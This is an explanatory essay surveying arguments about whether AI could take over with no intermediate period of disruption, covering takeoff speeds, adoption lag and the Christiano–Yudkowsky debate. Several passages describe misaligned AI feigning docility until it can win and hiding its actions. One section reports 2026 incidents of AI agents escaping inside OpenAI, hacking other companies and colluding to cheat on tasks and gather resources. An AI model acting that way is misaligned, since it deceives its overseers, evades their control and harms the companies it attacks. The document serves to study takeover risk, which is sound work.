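# Could AI take over suddenly, with no period of disruption first, and what roadblock would prevent that?

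## What does it mean to say there will be no intermediate period?

Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence expect one of two outcomes. AI may keep improving and, fairly smoothly, make the world far better, or AI systems may take control and human civilisation may end abruptly. These people do not expect either outcome to follow years of mass unemployment, AI-driven crime and failing institutions, with humans still in charge throughout. They make an exception for the case where a serious obstacle stops AI progress or slows it to a crawl. The world could then spend years with AI that is capable enough to cause this kind of turmoil but not capable enough to bring about either outcome.

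The essay *the future will be weirder than that*, written for people who work on animal welfare, makes a short version of this argument, in which only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows, because it hits a natural wall or because civilisation chooses to stop until someone knows how to make AI safe, or superintelligent AI makes the future radically strange. The author sees "no plausible middle ground" in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming carries on as before. This view further divides the strange future into one that goes well for people and one that does not.

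A *takeover* happens when AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. An *intermediate period* is a stretch of years in which AI is strong enough to disrupt society but too weak to take it over or to solve most of its problems. Three chaotic months before a takeover would be too short to count. A *roadblock* is an obstacle, such as a treaty or a technical failure, that halts or greatly slows AI progress for years.

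### Ability, visible change and power

People in this debate often don't distinguish between how fast AI ability grows, how much the outside world visibly changes, and who holds power. Each can change while the other two stay roughly the same.

AI ability can grow inside a laboratory. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent part of 2026 studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The main result, as summarised in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), was that AI ability at Anthropic grew about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The public could not have seen this for themselves, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative.

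In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects major changes even if AI ability freezes at its mid-2026 level, because the wider economy has only begun to use existing models. This is the *adoption lag*, the delay between an AI being able to do something and the economy using it for that. As an example of a long lag, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They doubt that AI will take as long. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own introduction.

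Power can shift without a jump in AI capability or any visible disruption. Suppose an army already uses an AI system to advise its commanders, and one day it lets the same system give the orders. The software is no more capable than it was the day before and daily life looks the same, but the system now controls the weapons. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought that someone could take over the world "without a step change in anything", though she considered this less likely.

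Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI ability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects society. This resolves many disagreements between computer scientists, who tend to forecast the ability, and economists, who tend to forecast the effects. But none of the three stages covers a change in power, which is what a takeover would be.

### The two thresholds and the window between them

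The *disruption threshold* is the level of AI ability at which society is visibly and widely disrupted. The *takeover threshold* is the level at which AI systems could take control if they tried. The *window* is the time between crossing the first and crossing the second. With ability as a single number that grows at a steady rate, the arithmetic is short:

window = (takeover threshold − disruption threshold) ÷ rate of growth

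Suppose that, at today's pace, AI would take six years to get from the disruption threshold to the takeover threshold. If progress becomes three times as fast, the window between them shrinks to two years. A roadblock has the opposite effect, slowing progress towards zero and so lengthening the window. If the takeover threshold is the lower of the two, the window is negative, and AI could take control before most people had noticed much disruption.

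The formula simplifies a great deal. AI ability is uneven, so one system can be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at running a shop, and nobody has a scale on which to mark either threshold. But the formula does show that "no intermediate period" combines guesses about how far apart the thresholds are, how fast AI is improving, and which threshold it will reach first.

Adoption lag complicates the disruption threshold in particular. Once AI can do most office work, society changes only when enough firms use it for that work, and by then the best systems will have improved further. A longer lag therefore raises the disruption threshold, bringing it closer to the takeover threshold or even past it.

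In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates these gaps, starting from when AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median guess is that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs ten years later, with a one-in-four chance that it takes less than three years. His median guess for AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is four years from the same starting point. So by his estimates, genius-level AI will probably exist before ordinary human-level AI has finished spreading.

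Alexander also defines a "point of no return", which is close to the takeover threshold. Past it, humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, either because the AI could kill them all at once or because AI already controlled so much of government and the economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. He calls his estimate of when this point arrives "hand-wavey". His median is again ten years after the clock starts, with a 25% chance that it takes less than three years and a 25% chance that it takes more than fifty.

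These figures do not imply the two-outcome view. In the single scenario that Alexander finds most likely, human-level AI arrives in 2031, AI automates more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and the point of no return comes around then or in the early 2040s. That scenario includes several years of very visible upheaval without any roadblock to cause it. A person can therefore believe that AI's abilities will grow faster than its adoption and still expect an intermediate period. The two-outcome view requires the stronger claim that AI will reach the takeover threshold before its effects have spread widely, or very soon after.

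Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, takes that possibility seriously. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows progress, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also argued that humans could have very little chance of controlling a system even if it was trained entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, AI could become capable of taking over before it spreads through the economy.

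During an intermediate period of any length, people might get a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming AI incident that falls short of catastrophe but could prompt a response. Alexander counts only an event that frightens people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. He gives even odds that one comes before the point of no return.

### Takeoff and the words around it

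*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to *superintelligence*, the usual name for AI that is much better than humans at almost every intellectual task.

*Continuous progress* means improvement without large jumps, and it can be fast or slow. Christiano once proposed a test for it in economic data, which Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Christiano predicted that it would complete a doubling in four years (about 19% growth a year) before the first one-year doubling (100% growth). Four years of 19% growth would be unprecedented, and people living through them would notice, so he was in effect predicting an intermediate period.

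Continuous progress does not guarantee an intermediate period. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano's view that merely very powerful AI will precede incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, but adds that the length of the gap is not part of the definition of continuous progress. Progress without jumps is still continuous if it all happens within a few months, so someone can deny that there will be an intermediate period without believing in sudden leaps.

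The usual reason to expect a short gap is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Sarma and colleagues set the threshold at automating all or nearly all AI research and development. Anthropic describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet".

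Finally, an AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Once the world crosses the takeover threshold, AI systems could take over, but whether they would depends on their goals. The two-outcome view therefore includes a good outcome as well as a bad one, because the world can cross the threshold without a takeover if very capable systems share human aims.

### Five worlds

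In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described five ways AI might turn out. They followed the example of Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds, one for each way that certain open problems about the difficulty of computation might be resolved, and they gave their worlds similarly playful names. They assigned no probabilities, and they warned that humanity could end up in a mixture of worlds or move from one to another. The last column of the table applies the definition of an intermediate period to their descriptions.

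| World | What AI becomes | What happens to people | Intermediate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Runs out of steam fairly soon, perhaps because costs rise too fast | Some jobs change; AI disappoints, as nuclear power did | No, progress stops too early |
| Futurama | Does many expert tasks at a small fraction of the cost, and remains a tool | A change as large as the industrial revolution, and mostly a good one | Yes |
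| AI-Dystopia | Much the same as in Futurama | Mass surveillance, heavy job losses, a tiny rich elite | Yes |
| Singularia | Improves itself ever faster and no longer needs human data or hardware | AIs act as benevolent gods and provide abundance | No |
| Paperclipalypse | Much the same as in Singularia | Humans die out, because the AIs oppose them or do not care | No |

Under the two-outcome view, the future will fall in one of the bottom two rows. A reader of the essay commented that one camp of AI worriers argues about Futurama versus AI-Dystopia, another argues about Singularia versus Paperclipalypse, and each takes its own pair for granted. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions but differ in who benefits and who holds power. Aaronson and Barak add that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia.

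Aaronson and Barak partly explain what keeps AI in the middle rows and out of the bottom ones. In their account of Singularia, AI "breaks out of the current paradigm" in which every gain in ability requires more data and more computation. So the middle worlds last only as long as progress keeps requiring more of both, or something else holds it back. Either limit is a roadblock, or close to one, though they do not use the word.

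Their account of Paperclipalypse raises a harder problem, because the AIs behave as docile tools, just as they would in Futurama, until they are ready to act. Aaronson and Barak write that there "need be no intermediate stage" in which an AI kills a few thousand people and raises the alarm. For a time, people on the way to Paperclipalypse could believe that they lived in Futurama and see no evidence against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, objected in the comments to the "weirdly-specific goal" that Aaronson and Barak gave the AIs in the standard version of the story. He argued that a jumble of a thousand small desires would lead to the same outcome, so long as none of them required humans to flourish. Barak replied that a thousand strong goals were basically the same as one.

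Anthropic believes the world is probably heading toward a future in which AI does most of the work of AI development, people still choose the research directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. That would be more change than in Futurama but less than in Singularia, and no roadblock would keep the world at that stage. People who hold the two-outcome view can accept that such a stage will come, but they have to maintain that it will be brief.

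By December 2026, AI already has several of the abilities that Aaronson and Barak gave to Futurama, including proving hard theorems. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI agents also finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is how long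 a human expert would need for a task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Anthropic reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, though the company's staff still decided which problems were worth working on.

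## Why would the outcome be either smooth success or sudden catastrophe?

Defenders of the two-outcome view have to explain why a stage in which AI works under human direction would be short, and why it could end in only two ways. Their argument has no standard version. Various authors defend parts of it, often while writing about something else, such as unemployment or animal welfare. Put together, the parts look like this:

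1. Unless it meets a roadblock, AI passes quickly from useful to superhuman.
2. AI that can cause lasting disruption across a whole society is nearly as capable as AI that can take the society over.
3. If superhuman AI is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended, it helps people to manage the changes it brings.
4. If it is misaligned, it has reason to behave well until it can win, so the road to catastrophe looks like the road to success until the end.
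5. Long turmoil therefore requires AI ability to linger above the disruption threshold and below the takeover threshold, and only a roadblock could hold it there.

Fast progress (1) and closely spaced thresholds (2) would leave little time for turmoil before AI was able to take over. After that, aligned AI (3) would prevent turmoil, while misaligned AI that bides its time (4) would give no early warning.

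The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors examine a shorter argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They classify "survival stories", in each of which one premise is false. In one, for example, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. Their argument is about whether humanity survives, so someone could accept all of it and still expect thirty years of chaos first. The two-outcome view therefore needs extra premises about speed and timing.

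### Could AI take over before it takes most jobs?

The most developed case for premise 2 concerns unemployment. Yudkowsky gave an early version in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), starting from the standard economics of automation. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so that 30 units of labour make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, some workers switch to buns, and the same 30 units now make 15 of each. Real economies have behaved like this for centuries. Farming in developed countries once employed 95% of people and now employs about 2%, but the other 93% did not end up idle.

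AI would break the pattern only if machines could do every job more cheaply than people, as cars came to do the work of horses. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, wages first rise as computers improve, because people who work with machines produce more, and later fall, because machines replace them. Yudkowsky deferred to Hanson on what would follow if AI rose slowly through IQs of 70, 80 and 90, but doubted that it would rise that slowly. He guessed that AI would improve itself far past human level before employers had time to replace everyone. Employers take years to adopt a technology, but those delays would not slow an AI that was rewriting its own code.

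Yudkowsky did not expect human programmers to improve broad AI gradually through the range of ordinary human ability, but since 2013 they have done something much like that. His point about adoption has held up better, because AI's abilities have grown much faster than the economy's use of them.

Holden Karnofsky, in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, asks what it would take to put more than three million American truck drivers out of work for good. AI would have to beat them at "essentially every economically valuable task", because drivers replaced by self-driving trucks would otherwise get other jobs. Karnofsky lists jobs that might survive a great deal of automation: caring for people who want human company, intricate manual work, interviewing neighbours, producing training data for AI, and perhaps even working on small picturesque farms. Such jobs could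 pay well, since automation elsewhere would leave customers with more money to spend on them. So for the least skilled tenth of people to find no work at all, machines would have to be able to do everything those people can. That could take human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skill.

He then compares this with AI that can do everything today's successful scientists and engineers do, which he calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). PASTA would need to be brilliant at some things, but it might not need a nurse's bedside manner or a plumber's dexterity. Karnofsky therefore sees a "solid chance" that PASTA comes first. In that case, AI could set off an explosion of new technology, and possibly kill everyone, while every adult still had some skill worth paying for. He suspects people who expect AI to replace labourers decades before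 scientists are assuming the same things will be hard for AI as for humans.

This is a good argument about permanent unemployment, but a society can be in turmoil without it. Karnofsky sets temporary job losses aside because the economy destroys and creates jobs every day. He may be dismissing them too quickly. If AI displaced drivers, translators, programmers and bookkeepers in the same two years, nearly all of them might eventually find work, but their unemployment in the meantime could still bring down governments.

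AI could also cause disruption that has little to do with jobs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, covers new bioweapons, drone swarms, mass persuasion and blackmail. An AI that helped a small group make a pathogen could do enormous damage without being able to take over. The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues also describes a takeoff model in which, under many settings, the world changes substantially before AI reaches full human level. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for permanent mass unemployment but doubtful for disruption in general.

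### How quickly and how evenly would AI improve?

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give a common reason to expect AI to pass quickly from useful to superhuman. Once computers can do a task at all, they usually go on to do it far better than people, spending little time at the human level. Within about a year, AI went from never winning a match against even the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the best. Bensinger and colleagues expect the same of AI with human-level generality. However, Go is a favourable example because every game ends with a clear winner and an AI can play millions of games against itself.

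In *the future will be weirder than that* (March 2026), Michael Dickens argues from the generality of AI as well as the speed of its progress. He disagrees with animal advocates who expect that AI will perfect cultivated meat but that the farm lobby will block it, as it might today. He thinks they treat AI as a way to speed up research, when an AI that is better than people at science will also be better at campaigning, policy and everything else. They therefore predict a revolution in one part of life and hardly any change in the rest. Dickens rules out that future, saying that AI progress must either slow or make the world radically strange.

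He allows that one roadblock, a cap on AI ability, would cause an intermediate period of disruption. If AI "(somehow)" stopped improving at the level of a person in the top 1%, he would expect close to 100% unemployment and probably the end of the present political order.

A commenter called Hodz objected that AI ability is uneven, so AI might replace all programmers and assist in nearly all mathematical research but still be unable to do investigative journalism, laboratory work or nursing. Dickens answered that this was "virtually impossible", because programming and the mathematics of machine learning are skills that speed up AI development. An AI with those skills would soon help produce an AI with the others.

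Hodz also pointed out that there may well be only two futures, but only because one of them, "AI progress slows", covers so many outcomes, including some in which AI transforms half the economy and stalls in the rest. This is a fair criticism. Dickens can say that there is no middle ground partly because he counts most of it as slowed progress, and how likely that is remains an open question. Another commenter, titotal, added that someone in 1965 would have struggled to imagine a future with immensely powerful computers in every pocket and no human spaceflight beyond the Moon. Dickens replied that it is reasonable to find AI too unpredictable to plan around, but that people who do cannot then predict that farm regulation will survive it.

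Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives reasons why AI's abilities might stay uneven. (Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023. His *The Shape of AI* describes systems that are very good at hard mathematics and bad at running a vending machine.) Developers can train AI intensively wherever they can check its answers quickly, as with proofs and programs, but they may have to wait years to find out whether a business strategy was any good. Much work also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. One of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown University manages grants using clumsy websites and out-of-date guidance, and has to know which person to call about an exception. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his instruments by trial and error. Some AI systems also have to work against opponents who are trying to trick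 them, which makes them risky to use in war or on the open web.

She considers Dickens's reply, that AI will automate AI research and so fix its own weaknesses, typical of people who expect the unevenness to disappear, and she says they might be right. But automated researchers would still need the missing information. A million copies of an excellent programmer would have to wait five years to learn how a five-year business plan turned out. They might, though, find ways to learn much more from much less information, and then the gaps would close quickly.

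Uneven ability can also support the two-outcome view. Karnofsky's case depends on it, since PASTA can arrive before mass unemployment only if AI is much better at research than at caring for people or handling tools. An AI would not need every human skill to take over. Strength in hacking, persuasion and strategy might be enough, even if it were clumsy in a chemistry lab. Toner herself thinks lasting unevenness is compatible with severe disruption soon and with AI that eventually outdoes people at nearly everything. She objects when people see where a trend is heading and ignore what happens on the way. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will predictably even out, but the fluid swirls for a long time first, and the swirls dominate what happens to any molecule inside it.

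*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a different objection to rapid progress, which is that human decision-making could slow it down. In one of the futures it classifies, transformative AI arrives but people keep making the decisions. Growth speeds up but does not explode, because it has to wait for human judgement. Growth explodes only if AI takes over the decisions too, whether or not its goals are good for people. A world where people keep deciding would therefore be a middle outcome that requires no technical barrier to AI progress. It might not last, since a company or country that let AI decide could outpace one that did not, and Forethought expects competition to push people to hand over more and more decisions.

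### Would aligned AI keep things calm?

*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Gopal Sarma, 2017) argues that if AI is aligned, a hard takeoff could be "less disruptive" than a soft one. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, while a soft takeoff takes months or years. Both terms describe only how fast AI becomes more intelligent, although the phrase "intelligence explosion" leads people to imagine sudden, violent change in the world. In Sarma's view, an AI far more intelligent than any person would also act with better information and greater skill. If its designers had given it the right values, and those values stayed stable, it would change the world with more care than a less capable system could.

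Sarma's conclusion depends on the AI being in charge of what changes. If people still make decisions, they will disagree, and an aligned AI cannot make all of them happy. Sarma's note has an example of this, in a passage on a different point, in which two people each want an apple. With two apples they have nothing to fight about, but with only one they may come into conflict, however good the AI's values are.

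Forethought describes an "all or nothing" view that it says is common among people who expect superintelligence: either humanity fails to align AI and permanently loses power, or it succeeds and uses AI to solve every other problem. Forethought disagrees, mainly because some dangers arrive before the AI that could deal with them. For example, a group of people might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. Forethought expects this risk to come earlier than AI takeover, because AI systems would find it easier to seize power with the help of willing humans who already have some. If the group succeeded, it would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. This would be a sudden catastrophe even though the AI did exactly what its users wanted.

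Other remedies work only if people start early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advisers might not speed that up much. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so they could agree to share now, before one of them wins the race and no longer has a reason to sign.

Forethought also imagines the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, with people thinking no faster than they did. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Forethought expects AI to speed up change by roughly this much, without assuming that the AI is misaligned. Christiano, who takes very fast progress seriously, sees "very little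 chance" that the transition will look smooth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that a transition that fast would not be smooth even if everything went as well as possible.

Alignment would not protect jobs either. An AI that does what its owners want will replace their workers if they ask it to. The end of paid work might be part of success with aligned superintelligence, if people without jobs received a share of the wealth. Forethought warns that a few people could keep most of it.

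Defenders of the two-outcome view can reply that many problems, including the search for new medicines, can wait for better AI, and Forethought agrees. They can also reply that good AI advisers would help governments cope, and that much of this turmoil would happen after AI was powerful enough to take over, so it would not count as an intermediate period as defined here. That last reply is correct, but people would still have to live through the ten years in question. Premise 3 looks too strong. Aligned AI would probably make the turmoil shorter and easier to survive, but that falls far short of making the change smooth.

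### Would misaligned AI wait?

A misaligned AI has a reason to cooperate while its developers can still retrain it or switch it off, because they would stop it if it tried to take over too early, and it may become strong enough to win if it waits.

Sceptics expect smaller failures to come first. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes one who predicted that AI systems would fail in less serious ways before any caused extinction, and that people would learn from the early failures, as they had begun to do with unfair algorithms. The survey calls this "not necessarily true", because developers may press on for the immediate benefits and leave the hard safety problems unsolved.

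The events of 2026 support the sceptics' prediction about small failures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and in July began hacking other companies. Groups of agents cooperated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources, rather than waiting until they could take over.

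Someone who accepts premise 4 can answer that it applies only to AI capable enough to judge its own chances, and that today's agents are too clumsy to hide. This may be right, but it makes the premise very hard to test. Open misbehaviour would show only that an AI was not yet capable enough, and an aligned AI and a patient misaligned one would both behave well. The OpenAI case also shows that outsiders can miss misbehaviour even when an AI barely tries to hide it. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI did not begin to admit what had happened until the end of July.

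If premise 4 is false, people will get warning shots, so a catastrophe would be less of a surprise, but it would not necessarily come later. Warning shots lengthen the window only if people respond by slowing AI down, and in that case the roadblock is the slowdown rather than the warning shots themselves.

### Are there only two possible outcomes?

The two-outcome view resembles the claim that the distant future will have either almost none or almost all of the value it could have, and critics often attack the two together. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a short blog post, graphs that claim as a distribution with peaks near 0% and 100%, but predicts a flatter one because the future, like the present, will probably be a compromise between many parties. The post also argues that weaker AI would change the world before any AI could develop useful nanotechnology,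 probably in ways that made the world more resilient. The author suspects that alignment is fairly easy and that people will find it easy to trade with AI systems.

Of these factors, resilience is the one that would affect an intermediate period. If people use weaker AI to repair software and guard against pandemics, a later AI will need to be more capable to take over, which would extend the intermediate period. The post does not estimate by how much, and weaker AI could also help attackers.

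Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls the two-peaked claim Dichotomy. On this view, nearly all the probability lies either on futures worth close to nothing or on futures of very high value, and no action can move the outcome in between. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested one reason to believe this: any sufficiently good civilisation may drift towards the best possible one over time. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in whatever comes close enough. It objects that an immortal dictator could run the world for almost any purpose, good, bad or middling, and that different groups might divide the future's resources and use them in very different ways.

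These objections are convincing, but they concern where the world ends up, not how it gets there. Forethought rejects Dichotomy and still thinks an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not. Someone who accepts Dichotomy could expect fifty years of disorder before either outcome.

Even with no intermediate period, the outcome could be neither a smooth success nor a sudden catastrophe, and a few authors describe such cases. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, superintelligence arrives without much trouble and is somewhat kind, but nobody has built really robust safeguards. The author guesses that most biological humans die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. In the discussion of Beth Barnes's *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value* (2021), a commenter worries about a near miss, in which an AI is aligned well enough to keep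 people alive but not well enough to let them have everything they value.

### Which premises matter most?

Very fast progress would keep the window short even if the thresholds were far apart. Someone confident of such progress can therefore concede nearly every objection to Karnofsky and still expect no intermediate period. If progress is steady, the thresholds must be close together for the window to be short, and Karnofsky's argument shows this only for permanent unemployment. So most of the case against an intermediate period depends on premise 1, that AI will pass quickly from useful to superhuman.

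The claim that success would be smooth depends on premise 3 and is harder to defend. Even if well-aligned AI advanced very quickly, the first years could be frightening, with people fighting over who controls the AI and who shares in what it produces.

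## If AI improves continuously, must disruption come before takeover?

The obvious objection to AI passing quickly from useful to superhuman is that engineers nearly always build a poor version of a machine before a good one. If AI follows this pattern, mediocre AI will disrupt society well before any AI can take over, so there would be an intermediate period even if no roadblock slowed progress.

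Christiano made this case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Yudkowsky later went through it passage by passage in a chat session, and the transcript also covers the conversation that followed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They agreed that progress would be extremely fast once AI matched humans in every area, but disagreed about what the world would look like just before that.

### Christiano's prediction about world output

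Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that AI slightly worse than the most powerful kind would have almost as large an effect on the world. He therefore expected the most powerful systems to arrive in a world where "everything is already going crazy". He thought his opponents were imagining a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage. He counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern, and he admitted that he did not feel he understood the opposing view.

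His test, that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one, follows from this argument. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he wrote that AI not yet able to double output in a year might still raise it by 50%. History gives the prediction some support. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20, with the current one taking longer than 20. None took less than a third as long as the one before. Going straight from today's pace to a doubling within a year would be a far more abrupt change than any on that list.

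Daniel Kokotajlo looked for exceptions in the older estimates. One possible exception, which did not qualify, was the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled although it had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years taken as a whole. It was ruled out because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

The test measures the economy, though, and the economy could fail it while AI improved quite steadily. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI runs and everything else. While AI's part is tiny, very rapid growth in it hardly moves the total. A reply to the post gives a numerical example in which AI and people do interchangeable work and AI's output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces about as much as people do, because the total then goes from two units (one each) to four (three from AI and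 one from people). In the four years before that, AI's output rose from almost nothing to one unit. With a little ordinary growth in what people produce, this slightly more than doubled the total, so Christiano's prediction comes true in this example.

If AI's output grew tenfold each year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as people. Assuming the human part grew at an ordinary 3% a year, total output would have risen by only about a quarter in the previous four years. The prediction would therefore fail even though AI's output grew at a constant rate throughout.

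### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing on its usual trend, at perhaps 5% a year, until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no years of 20% or 50% growth before that.

He agreed that weaker systems come first, just as the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical. But he objected to the inference that slightly weaker AI would have only slightly smaller effects. An earlier system can contain 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one without having 95% of its ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added rather little to existing AI techniques, but it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Similarly, nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

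Yudkowsky also argued that the world itself contains thresholds. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would still wait to act until it was confident of hiding everything. Regulation creates similar thresholds for useful AI, but an AI trying to take over would not seek approval. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval and production take months. An AI that can drive a car adds nothing to the economy until a government allows it on the road.

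Yudkowsky's remaining argument was about AI research. A system might help with a dozen experiments inside a laboratory for a while, with no visible effect on the economy. The next version might be good enough to improve itself substantially, and its excited developers might then give it ten times the computing power. He offered this as one possible story among many, to illustrate how the earlier system could have 95% of the later one's code but far less than 95% of its impact.

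Scott Alexander illustrates the general point on Astral Codex Ten with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Someone who later found the right scale would see the same steady growth in both years.

Of these arguments, the one about thresholds in the world supports the two-outcome view most strongly, because it would hold even if AI's abilities never jumped. But Yudkowsky took his examples from medicine and driving, which governments regulate heavily. No regulator has to approve an AI that writes software, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. Weak AI has therefore had large effects in at least one industry before any takeover, as Christiano expected. It has not yet brought growth close to the 19% a year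 that his test requires. The sooner someone expects output to double within a year, the less reason they have to expect a four-year doubling first.

### Are chimpanzees a warning?

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but otherwise similar, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If an AI slightly less capable than one that could take over were like a chimpanzee compared to a human, it would be nearly useless, and there would be little disruption before the more capable AI arrived.

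He answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology, and that the abilities that later proved so powerful arose almost by accident. Developers do try to make AI useful, so they would make any easy improvement long before such improvements could add up to a leap. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from nothing to millions overnight, whereas a company that cared about profit would have had salespeople from the start.

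Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping flint and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also build reactors. He inferred that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up a huge range of new abilities at once, and that AI developers might stumble on something like it. He thought Christiano was assuming that progress is smooth by default and dismissing the one clear counterexample because its circumstances were different.

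*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives another reason to doubt the comparison. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) Humans may have pulled ahead of apes mainly because language let them share discoveries, not because each person was much cleverer than an ape. If so, we can learn little from that leap about what happens when a single mind gets somewhat better. Today's AI systems also start with a great deal of recorded human knowledge, so they already have much of this benefit.

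The comparison is also a poor guide to timing. Alexander took the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans as a share of 500 million years of animal evolution, applied that share to the history of AI since the 1950s, and got about one year. He called this calculation "very very unlikely and forced", which seems right. Human evolution shows that smooth growth in a brain can produce an abrupt change in ability, but not where such a point might lie for AI. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, accepts this, saying that AI might need only to be three or four times larger, or might need a new design and a decade of research.

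Analogies like these rarely change anyone's mind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mostly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Two guests, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, agreed about what current systems could do and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Forecasts about speed can at least draw on the record of other technologies.

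### How often do technologies jump?

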